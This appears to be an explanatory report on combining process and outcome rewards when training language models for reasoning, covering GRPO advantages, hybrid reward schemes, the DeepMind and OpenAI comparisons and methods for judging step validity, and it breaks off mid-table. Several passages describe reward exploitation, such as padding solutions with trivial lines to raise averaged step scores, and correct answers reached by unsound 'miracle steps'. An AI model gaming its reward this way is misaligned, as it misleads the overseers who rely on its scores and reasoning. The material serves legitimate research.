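# Combining Process and Outcome Rewards in Reasoning Training: What the Comparisons Show

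## What are process and outcome rewards, and how can they be combined?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. AI developers use it to make large language models better at problems that need several steps of reasoning, mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is usually 1 or 0. A *process reward* measures the quality of the intermediate reasoning steps. The choice between them matters mainly for solutions on which they disagree, such as a correct answer reached through unsound steps. The rules for combining the two, known as *hybrid schemes*, differ mostly in how they treat these solutions.

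In each round of training, the model writes several complete responses, called *rollouts*, to a question. The rollouts differ because the model picks each *token* (a word or word fragment) partly at random. A program or a second model assigns each rollout a reward. An update then changes the model's parameters slightly, making the token choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms, in which the state is the question plus the text so far and the action is the next token. An outcome reward gives zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole reward. A process reward also gives rewards at intermediate points in the response.

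### One question, four rollouts

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, print a model's answer to the following puzzle. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, but nobody knows whether it is too heavy or too light. What is the smallest number of weighings on a balance scale that will identify it? The correct answer is two. Suppose a model writes these four rollouts:

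- **A, right and sound.** It weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin. If the pans balance, the 5-gram coin is the fake. If they tilt, it weighs the 2- and 3-gram coins against the 5-gram coin, and the two results together identify the fake. A single weighing has only three possible results for four coins, so two is the minimum.
- **B, right but flawed.** It weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The pans would tilt even if every coin were genuine, so the weighing gives no information. The rollout draws conclusions from it anyway and answers two.
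- **C, wrong but mostly sound.** It makes the same two weighings as A, overlooks that the direction of the tilt already settles the matter, adds a third weighing and answers three.
- **D, wrong and flawed.** It compares single coins with each other as if they ought to weigh the same, and answers four.

Rollout B comes from Ye and colleagues. The other three rollouts and all four step scores are made up for illustration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D.

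An outcome reward gives A and B the same score. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) states the usual rule as a formula in which the reward is 1 if a rule-based verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. Let α be the share of rollouts with valid reasoning, and let ε be the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer. Ye and colleagues show that if valid reasoning always reaches the right answer, the expected reward is about α + ε(1 − α). With α at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the expected reward is 0.6, and a sixth of it goes to rollouts like B. Training on this reward reinforces whatever those rollouts did.

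An outcome reward can come from a rule-based checker or, where no answer key exists, from a trained *outcome reward model* (ORM), which reads a solution and predicts whether it ends in a correct answer. An ORM can make mistakes, which a checker with a reliable answer key rarely does, so comparisons in this field usually use the checker as their baseline.

### Where step scores come from

The corresponding tool for steps is a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each new step given the question and the steps before it. Researchers train it on labelled steps, and the labels come from quite different sources.

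Step labels can come from human annotators. PRM800K, a dataset that Liu and colleagues describe, contains human step labels for solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Such labels are expensive, and reference solutions are a cheaper source where they exist. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generate arithmetic word problems from a graph in which every quantity points to the quantities it depends on. A program parses the model's solution into the same kind of graph and compares it with the reference graph, checking each node for the right quantity, dependencies and numerical value. The step score is the average over the reference graph's nodes. This method needs no PRM, but it works only for problems built this way.

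Labels can also come from sampled continuations. The researcher cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. If six of eight attempts do, the step scores 0.75. This method requires only an answer key and a lot of sampling. OmegaPRM, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, reduces the sampling with binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, and if they still succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half.

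A fourth option is to ask another language model to judge each step. Some researchers also sample continuations and base their labels on where the two methods agree.

These labels measure different things. Liu and colleagues separate *correctness* labels, which record whether a step is valid, from *value* labels, which record how likely the solution is to end well from that step. Sampling continuations from a step produces a value label. An invalid step can therefore score well if a strong model recovers from it, while a valid step can score poorly because it leads to a calculation the model usually gets wrong. Two papers that both report a "process reward" may have rewarded different properties, and whether a trace is judged sound depends on how its steps were labelled.

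Turning the labels into a reward requires two more choices. The first is how to divide a solution into steps. Ye and colleagues start a new step at every line break, while other methods merge neighbouring steps or split the text where the model's confidence changes. The second is how to combine the step scores into one. If nine steps in a ten-step solution score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.9 and the minimum is 0. Averaging also allows *reward exploitation*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better, because a model can raise its average by padding the solution with trivial correct lines.

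### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Most of the hybrids in this report build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls "the workhorse" of reasoning training. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question.

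The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*: its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. In symbols, for a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G and average r̄,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ, where σ = √( (1/G) · Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² ).

*MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on medical images, writes the standard deviation in this form, with division by G and a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

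With outcome reward only, the four coin rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *VeriGate* (2026) stresses that every step of a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces B's worthless weighing as much as A's good one, and discourages C's first weighing even though it is identical to A's.

*VeriGate* raises the further problem that if all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Step scores can break such ties, but this is risky because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. Suppose all four answers are right and the step scores added to their outcome rewards are 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. These differences may be pure noise in the PRM, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.41, 0,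 0 and +1.41, so a difference of 0.01 moves the model more than a right answer did in the coin example. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO without this division, which would make the largest advantage in this group 0.01.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO, which keeps a separate score for each step. It normalises these scores over all the steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. The four-rollout example is simpler and uses a single step score per rollout.

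### Four families of hybrid

Here, o is the outcome reward (1 or 0) and s is the step score. Most of the schemes for combining them that matter for the comparisons belong to four families.

A **weighted sum**, which Zhang and colleagues use, combines the two signals as r = α·o + (1 − α)·s. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the coin rollouts receive rewards of 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10.

An **outcome gate** gives the process reward only when the answer is right. The simplest version multiplies the outcome and process rewards, r = o·s, so the combined rewards are 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.

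A **strict gate** gives the full outcome reward only if the answer is right and every step is valid: r = o if the steps pass, otherwise 0. Zhang and colleagues can require a perfect match with their reference graph, but a PRM rarely gives a perfect score, so a researcher using one has to choose a threshold. If scores of 0.5 or higher pass, only A receives a reward.

A **filter** leaves the reward alone, r = o, and uses the step scores to decide which rollouts take part in the update. Ye and colleagues sample more rollouts than they need, sort the right and the wrong answers into separate groups, and keep numbers from each that are as equal as possible. Among right answers they keep the highest step scores. Among wrong answers, one version of the method keeps the lowest and another chooses at random. If the filter keeps two of the four coin rollouts, it keeps A and drops B. The first version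 also drops C and keeps D, so that the update does not punish C's mostly sound steps. (The ranking formula in the paper multiplies the step score by an outcome reward of −1 for wrong answers and, read literally, would keep C. The rule here follows the paper's stated aim, which is to remove rollouts whose two signals conflict.)

The table gives the reward of each rollout, followed by its GRPO advantage.

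| Rollout | Outcome only | Weighted sum | Outcome gate | Strict gate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 0.9) | 1 → +1.00 | 0.95 → +1.29 | 0.90 → +1.55 | 1 → +1.73 | 1 → +1.00 |
| B (right, 0.4) | 1 → +1.00 | 0.70 → +0.51 | 0.40 → +0.20 | 0 → −0.58 | dropped |
| C (wrong, 0.8) | 0 → −1.00 | 0.40 → −0.43 | 0 → −0.88 | 0 → −0.58 | dropped |
| D (wrong, 0.2) | 0 → −1.00 | 0.10 → −1.37 | 0 → −0.88 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −1.00 |

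Every scheme encourages A and discourages D, but they differ on B and C. The strict gate discourages B as much as D, even though B's answer is right. The outcome gate gives B a small advantage of +0.20, but only because the group is weak. If a second rollout as good as A replaced C, B's advantage would fall to −0.40. Training can therefore encourage a rollout early on and discourage the same rollout later, once the model produces better ones. Both gates give a wrong answer no credit, however good its steps were. The strict gate also rewards fewer rollouts, so without A the model would learn nothing from this group.

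Only the weighted sum rewards C for its steps, and the amount depends on α. Zhang and colleagues tested α = 0.2, among other values. At that weight, C receives 0.64 and B receives 0.52, so C's advantage is positive (+0.29) and B's is slightly negative (−0.15). The update therefore reinforces C's wrong answer and discourages B's right one. That may do little harm when the step score comes from an exact reference graph, as it does in their work. It is riskier with a PRM that makes mistakes.

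Standard GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so o + s and 0.5·o + 0.5·s give identical advantages, but the size of the outcome reward relative to the step score does matter. Ye and colleagues' baseline adds the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the outcome reward. This equals a weighted sum with α of about 0.56 if a wrong answer scores 0, or about 0.71 if it scores −1, as in the paper's definition of the outcome reward.

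Gates vary in the same way. Liu and colleagues write that Posterior-GRPO, a method for training on code, adds the process reward to the outcome reward when the outcome is correct. This is closer to r = o + o·s than to r = o·s, and it would change B's advantage from +0.20 to +0.68.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A paper that reports a gain from one of these schemes has usually changed more than the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the factors confounded with the reward: the learning algorithm, the choice and labelling of data, the quality of value estimates, and how the model samples its answers. It concludes that reported gains are often hard to interpret and harder to reproduce.

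Most direct comparisons hold the base model and the training questions fixed, since these are the easiest to control. Even then, the result applies only to that base model. Outsiders cannot inspect the pre-training data of public models, so they cannot tell how much of a gain is new skill and how much comes from material the model had already seen. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own models from scratch on synthetic problems, but these models have only 100 million parameters, far fewer than any model people use for serious mathematics.

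Matching compute takes more care, because scoring steps uses compute and filters discard rollouts that have already been generated. *Matched compute* means that every method gets the same total budget, including sampling and step scoring. Ye and colleagues count one unit for generating a rollout, three for training on it and one for running the PRM over it, which is a rough but usable measure. By that count, plain GRPO that samples and trains on 8 rollouts uses 32 units per question. A filter that samples 16, scores 16 and trains on 8 uses 56, which is 75 per cent more, although both methods update on the same number of rollouts. The fairer comparison is with GRPO that samples and trains on 16, which uses 64 units. Ye and colleagues also run that comparison.

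Tuning effort is harder for readers to judge. A hybrid has settings that plain outcome reward lacks, such as a weight, a threshold or the choice of PRM, and each one gives researchers another chance to find a value that scores well by luck. Researchers may also tune a baseline too little when it is somebody else's method. Ye and colleagues state that they tuned each method to its best setting, but they took the 0.8 weight for their weighted-sum baseline from an earlier paper, and a weight that suited one model and dataset may not suit another.

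Training also involves a lot of randomness, in the order of the questions and in every sampled token, so two runs of the same method with different random seeds will end at somewhat different accuracies. A gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better. Careful researchers run each method with several seeds and report the spread.

The last condition is that both methods have access to the same information. If one method learns from human step labels, a reference solution or a stronger model's verdicts, and the other learns only from final answers, a win may show only that more information helps. Zhang and colleagues' hybrids have this advantage because the reference graph gives them information that the outcome-only baseline lacks. Their test also counts a response as correct only if its steps, as well as its answer, match the reference graph, and the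 hybrids are trained to produce matching steps. PRMs built from sampled continuations allow a fairer comparison because their labels derive from the same answer key that the baseline uses. The extra resource they need is mostly compute, which a researcher can also give the baseline.

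## What did the first direct comparisons find?

Two papers from before GRPO shaped the debate, but they tested different things. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained models with outcome labels and with step labels, and found that outcome labels did about as well. A year later an OpenAI team found that step labels did clearly better, but it used them to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

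### Ten models on school arithmetic

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, started every experiment from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers, 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They report the share of test problems with a wrong final answer and, separately, the *trace error rate*, which is the share of correctly answered responses with at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model reached the correct answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

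Some of the models began *few-shot*, with only five worked examples in the prompt. Others began with *imitation*, meaning the researchers first fine-tuned them on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Imitation is already a form of process supervision, because the model learns every step that a person wrote.

Most models then went through *expert iteration*. The model writes many attempts, a rule picks some of them, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the picks, and the cycle repeats. This works more like a filter than like GRPO, since the model never learns from bad attempts. The researchers compared three rules:

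- Final-answer training keeps solutions that reach the right answer.
- ORM training samples 96 solutions per problem and keeps the one that an ORM scores highest.
- PRM training builds a solution one step at a time. The model proposes 96 versions of the next step, a PRM picks one, and the model continues from there.

The ORM learned from far more data than the PRM. It was trained on 96 sampled solutions for each training problem, labelled by an automatic answer check. The PRM was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this dataset was small, the researchers initialised the PRM with the ORM's parameters, which means the PRM also drew on outcome labels.

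At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. When there was no reward model, the researchers took the most common answer. Otherwise, they used *reranking*, which meant adding up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reached each answer, choosing the answer with the highest total, and returning its best-scoring solution. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten models.

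| Start | Further training | Choice among 96 samples | Trace error, % (rater range) | Answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitation | Final answer | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Imitation | None | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Few-shot | Final answer | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Imitation | Final answer | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
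| Imitation | None | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitation | None | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation | ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Imitation | PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The most striking contrast is between few-shot final-answer training with ORM reranking (12.4 per cent trace error, 16.6 per cent answer error) and imitation plus ORM training (3.4 and 12.7 per cent). But these models differ in their starting point as well as their training signal, and the starting point explains most of the gap in trace error. A model that starts from imitation and still trains only on final answers has a trace error of 3.7 per cent with ORM reranking. Replacing final-answer training with ORM training then lowers trace error by only 0.3 points, though it lowers answer error by 1.5. The 3.7 per cent figure, which appears in the paper's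 own table, contradicts its summary of key results, which states that every model trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4 per cent at best.

ORM and PRM training produced nearly equal results. The difference in trace error was about one solution in 200, and the difference in answer error was about three problems out of 1,319. This is weak evidence against step labels, because the PRM had far fewer solutions to learn from and PRM training used a different search, which chose solutions one step at a time. When the researchers used that kind of search at test time, answer error rose by about a percentage point with the PRM, often because all 96 proposed steps contained the same mistake.

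### How far the trace errors can be trusted

The ranges in the table show how much the raters disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, the upper figure counts it if either did, and the main figure is the average. For imitation plus ORM training, the lower figure is zero because the raters never both found an error in the same solution. Across the evaluation they gave the same verdict 87 per cent of the time, but most solutions were sound, so two careless raters would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and runs up to 1, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen trace errors, one of which they would have accepted themselves. A rater had rejected it because of a blank step.

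The ranges for the weakest and strongest reranked models overlap (2.1–22.8 and 0.0–6.8), but the weaker model does worse on either way of counting. The evidence is weaker for another of the paper's main claims, that training few-shot models against an ORM instead of final answers cuts trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. If only the errors that both raters found are counted, the rate rises slightly, from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent, so the improvement comes entirely from solutions on which the raters disagreed.

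Reranking also accounts for much of what looks like an effect of training. The imitation model had a trace error of 11.4 per cent with majority voting. ORM reranking reduced this to 4.4 per cent without changing the model, and adding ORM training lowered it to 3.4. Seven of the eight percentage points therefore came from choosing better among the samples. The paper gives no trace error for models trained with a reward model but tested without one, so we cannot tell whether that training made the reasoning itself sounder.

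The effect of training on accuracy is easier to isolate, because the paper also reports answer error for a single greedy response, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. On this measure, the imitation model got 41.1 per cent of problems wrong. Final-answer training reduced this to 35.0 per cent, PRM training to 34.4 and ORM training to 31.2. The largest reduction came from the ORM, the reward model trained without human step labels. The researchers chose the best of five training rounds by test error, which makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.

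The model with the lowest error on both measures combined process and outcome supervision. It learned what good steps look like from human solutions, and an ORM trained on outcome labels was used both to train it and to rerank its solutions. But none of the ten models received a reward that added an outcome score to a step score, or that credited steps only when the answer was right, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weighted sums and gates that came later.

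### Why an outcome model learned to judge steps

The ORM's strong results are surprising at first, because it was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. On a validation set of 162 solutions, Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time and the outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time.

Part of this could be an artefact of how ORMs learn. If a solution begins well and goes wrong at the end, even its good steps are labelled "incorrect". An ORM that reads only the beginning cannot predict the later mistake, so it will tend to rate the good steps as correct, contradicting its own training labels. But the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on the last step alone, where no later mistake is possible. They suggest that the ORM could predict the outcome either by solving the problem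 internally and comparing answers or by detecting bad steps, and that the second was probably easier to learn.

That explanation depends on two conditions that GSM8K happens to meet. The first is that bad steps usually lead to wrong answers; otherwise, spotting them would not help predict the outcome. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions from twelve newer models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5 per cent on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent on two sets of harder olympiad problems. On the hardest set, an ORM that rejected every flawed solution would reject about half of the solutions with correct answers. The second condition is that judging the steps is easier than working out the answer. A stronger model may solve a school problem itself and largely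 ignore the reasoning.

There is also a theoretical reason not to dismiss outcome labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step feedback, provided the training data cover the relevant solutions well enough. A polynomial factor can still be large when solutions are long, so large practical differences remain possible. The result suggests that their cause may lie in the training algorithms as well as in the labels.

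### A harder test, with 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied the same question at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to write each step on a new line and then left it unchanged. This *generator* wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH. For each problem, each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer.

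The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2 per cent of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4 per cent, a difference of 29 problems. Majority voting reached 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct, which slightly penalises long solutions: ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. Using the lowest step score instead gave 77.6 per cent, so the PRM's lead does not depend on multiplying the probabilities.

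The PRM was trained on PRM800K, a set of step labels for about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but still scored well with the latest version of the PRM. These solutions are especially informative to label because each must contain a mistake that the PRM missed. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

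It also made the main comparison uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times as large as the PRM's and with a very different mix of right and wrong answers. The researchers therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, whose pre-training had used about 200 times less compute. The large PRM took the place of the human annotators, and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. Only the labels differed:

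- a verdict on each step, up to the first error;
- one verdict on the whole solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- one verdict from checking the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200, averaged over three random seeds. At 200 solutions per problem, whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of answer checking. The gap between those two reflects the harm done by right answers with wrong reasoning. Step labels have a further advantage because they show where a solution went wrong. They carry the same information as a whole-solution verdict when a solution is fully sound, but they also locate the first mistake in a flawed one, so the small PRM does not have to learn this by comparing thousands of failures.

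The advantage also held on 234 questions from calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics exams that were too new to have been in the pre-training data. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, the PRM got 72.9 per cent right, the ORM 63.8 and majority voting 61.3. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and DeepMind's mainly to the amount of step labelling. Their curves suggest that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision produce similarly good reward models, which is roughly what DeepMind compared. This explanation is plausible for reranking, where DeepMind's PRM was only slightly ahead of its ORM (14.1 against 14.8 per cent answer error). OpenAI ran no equivalent of DeepMind's *training* runs, so its results don't show how more step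 labels would have affected them. The OpenAI team also graded only the final answers of the solutions that the PRM picked, not their trace error.

### Picking an answer is not the same as training on the score

The paper states that it did not try to improve the generator with reinforcement learning, and that "process supervision" refers to the labels the reward model receives. This matters because a reward model can be good at scoring solutions but poor for training a generator, or the reverse.

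When a reward model only selects among solutions from a fixed generator, it will sometimes pick a bad solution that it overrates, but the generator will not produce more like it as a result. In training, the generator changes in response to the scores. If the PRM overrates solutions with a certain flaw, training rewards them and makes them more common each round, until the PRM is scoring text unlike anything it learned from. The OpenAI PRM did overrate some solutions with subtle counting mistakes, including one that missed half of the possible cases.

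Even selection can expose such weaknesses if the pool is large enough. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, because a bigger pool contained more wrong solutions that it mistook for right ones. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same samples. That is encouraging, but selecting from 1,860 samples of a fixed model is a much weaker test than training a model towards high scores over thousands of updates. Selection also needs only the top-ranked solution to be right, while GRPO uses the score of every rollout in the group, so errors in scoring mediocre solutions affect the update too.

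The step labels trained only the PRM, which doesn't write solutions. The generator was fine-tuned on solutions chosen for their correct final answers, only to teach it the format. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurred this distinction. It opens by saying that the company had trained a model to solve mathematical problems "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and adds that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse.

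Papers on reinforcement learning have since cited the result as support for rewarding steps. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) presents Lightman and colleagues' PRMs as the solution to sparse outcome rewards and describes them as consistently better than ORMs on reasoning tasks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), discussing the limits of rewards that arrive only at the end, cites the DeepMind and OpenAI papers as showing that PRMs are more reliable than ORMs. The OpenAI paper supports that claim for selection, but the DeepMind paper offers only weak support, since its PRM was barely ahead in reranking and no better in training.

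Two other papers describe the experiment more precisely. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes it as a change to the verifier that picks among a model's solutions. It reports a gain of about 8 per cent, which matches the relative increase from 72.4 to 78.2. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) also says that the advantage appeared in training reward models.

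A later experiment suggests how much of a PRM's advantage in selecting answers can be lost when it is used for training. *ScalePRM* (2025) used reward models to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning and measured average accuracy on three mathematics tests. Training with an ORM reached 33.5 per cent and training with a plain PRM reached 34.0, a gap small enough to be noise. Training with a PRM that generated written reasoning before scoring each step reached 41.1 per cent. Step-level rewards can therefore help, but in that experiment the benefit depended on how the PRM produced its scores. Other attempts to train on PRM scores ended in reward exploitation, which selection tests cannot reveal.

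## How do studies tell whether the steps behind a right answer are valid?

A program can check a final answer against a key, but most written reasoning has no key. To test whether one reward produces sounder reasoning than another, researchers need another method, such as human review, exact checkers, sampled continuations or model judges, each of which detects different flaws. The choice matters most when the same method, or a similar model, also supplies the reward, because training then moves the model towards whatever that method accepts.

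### Human readers

Human readers usually check a solution up to the first major mistake and stop there, since later steps may depend on it. This gives the share of flawed solutions but not the number of errors in each. Readers can in principle catch any kind of error, but they are slow, they must understand the mathematics, and they disagree, as DeepMind's raters did even on school arithmetic.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine solutions with right answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards. The annotators excluded four problems that were too hard for them or whose solutions they could not follow with confidence. They found six kinds of flaw in the rest, sometimes several in one solution.

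| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the result for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused lines, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
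| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A lenient marker might forgive the unchecked division, while a strict one would reject all six. Two studies can therefore report different error rates for the same solutions.

Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models of the time on 32 questions. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. The researchers had picked questions on which the small model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered correctly, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

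### Exact checks against known steps

Researchers who generate their own problems can avoid human disagreement. Checking solutions against the reference graphs of Zhang and colleagues exposes any error in the steps that the graph contains, but it also lowers the score of a valid solution that uses different intermediate quantities, and it does not penalize false statements about anything outside the graph.

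For ordinary problems, a researcher can instead list the steps a good solution needs. Mang and colleagues write such a rubric for each problem, but a language model then decides whether the solution meets it, so that model's mistakes affect the results.

In formal logic, a verifier can check each step exactly without requiring the solution to follow a single reference route. In one puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that a system is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. The puzzle includes a rule that permits this conclusion, but the solution doesn't cite it. The formal verifier rejects the step, while the language models used as evaluators accept it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to gap-filling, meaning that the evaluators supply the missing rule themselves. Many human readers would probably accept the step too, so the verifier is stricter than some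 purposes require.

### Why continuations measure promise

Sampling continuations from a step estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. A false step can still score well, especially when the model can find the answer without the reasoning.

Mang and colleagues tested how often the 4-billion-parameter model could reach the correct answer without any working. They made it answer immediately and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the list included the correct answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems. It did so for 83 per cent of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, against 63 per cent of those on which its solutions had other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers. A single continuation would succeed less often than a list of 64 guesses. Even so, a continuation from a nonsensical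 step can succeed because the model jumps to an answer it already knows, and the step then gets a good score.

### Model judges and CoT-Pass@K

Most large studies use a language model as the judge, since it can read thousands of solutions in any format. Ye and colleagues prompt one to find the earliest flawed step even when the answer is right, and to count guessing and skipped steps as flaws. To test such judges, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) gave three frontier models altered solutions from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. The models were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that one existed. All three also gave high completeness scores to solutions with much of the reasoning missing.

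A judge of this kind is central to a dispute about what outcome reward teaches. Researchers often report *Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Several studies found that outcome training raises Pass@1, but that the base model catches up with or overtakes the trained model when K is large. One interpretation is that training only helps the model find solutions it could already produce in fewer attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that many of the correct answers the base model finds only at large K have invalid reasoning. They introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

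Both measures use the same formula. If a model writes G samples for a question and c of them count as successes,

Pass@K = 1 − C(G − c, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. CoT-Pass@K simply uses a smaller c. Suppose four of eight samples have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of them. Pass@2 is then 79 per cent and CoT-Pass@2 is 25 per cent.

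Wen and colleagues used a judge model with 8 billion parameters to check each trace three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-only training. On the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American math competition, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

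The paper also offers a theoretical reason why outcome reward should help. If valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, then valid rollouts have a positive GRPO advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage. In the earlier case, half of the rollouts are valid and always succeed, the invalid half succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the average reward is 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.49, so valid rollouts get +0.82 and invalid ones average −0.82. Invalid rollouts with wrong answers get −1.22, but those with right answers get +0.82, the same as valid ones. Outcome training therefore makes invalid reasoning rarer overall but still reinforces it when it reaches the right answer.

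Training also favours valid reasoning less strongly on easy questions. If invalid reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the average advantage of valid rollouts falls to +0.23. This may help explain what Wen and colleagues saw when they repeated the training. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose steadily, but on easy training questions a substantial fraction of responses still had flawed reasoning when accuracy was close to 100 per cent.

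### What the critics found

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step by deliberately adding errors to solutions. They took 720 solutions with right answers, made four flawed copies of each, and asked three judges to assess all five versions under the metric's original instructions. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge approved in a majority of its verdicts.

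| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
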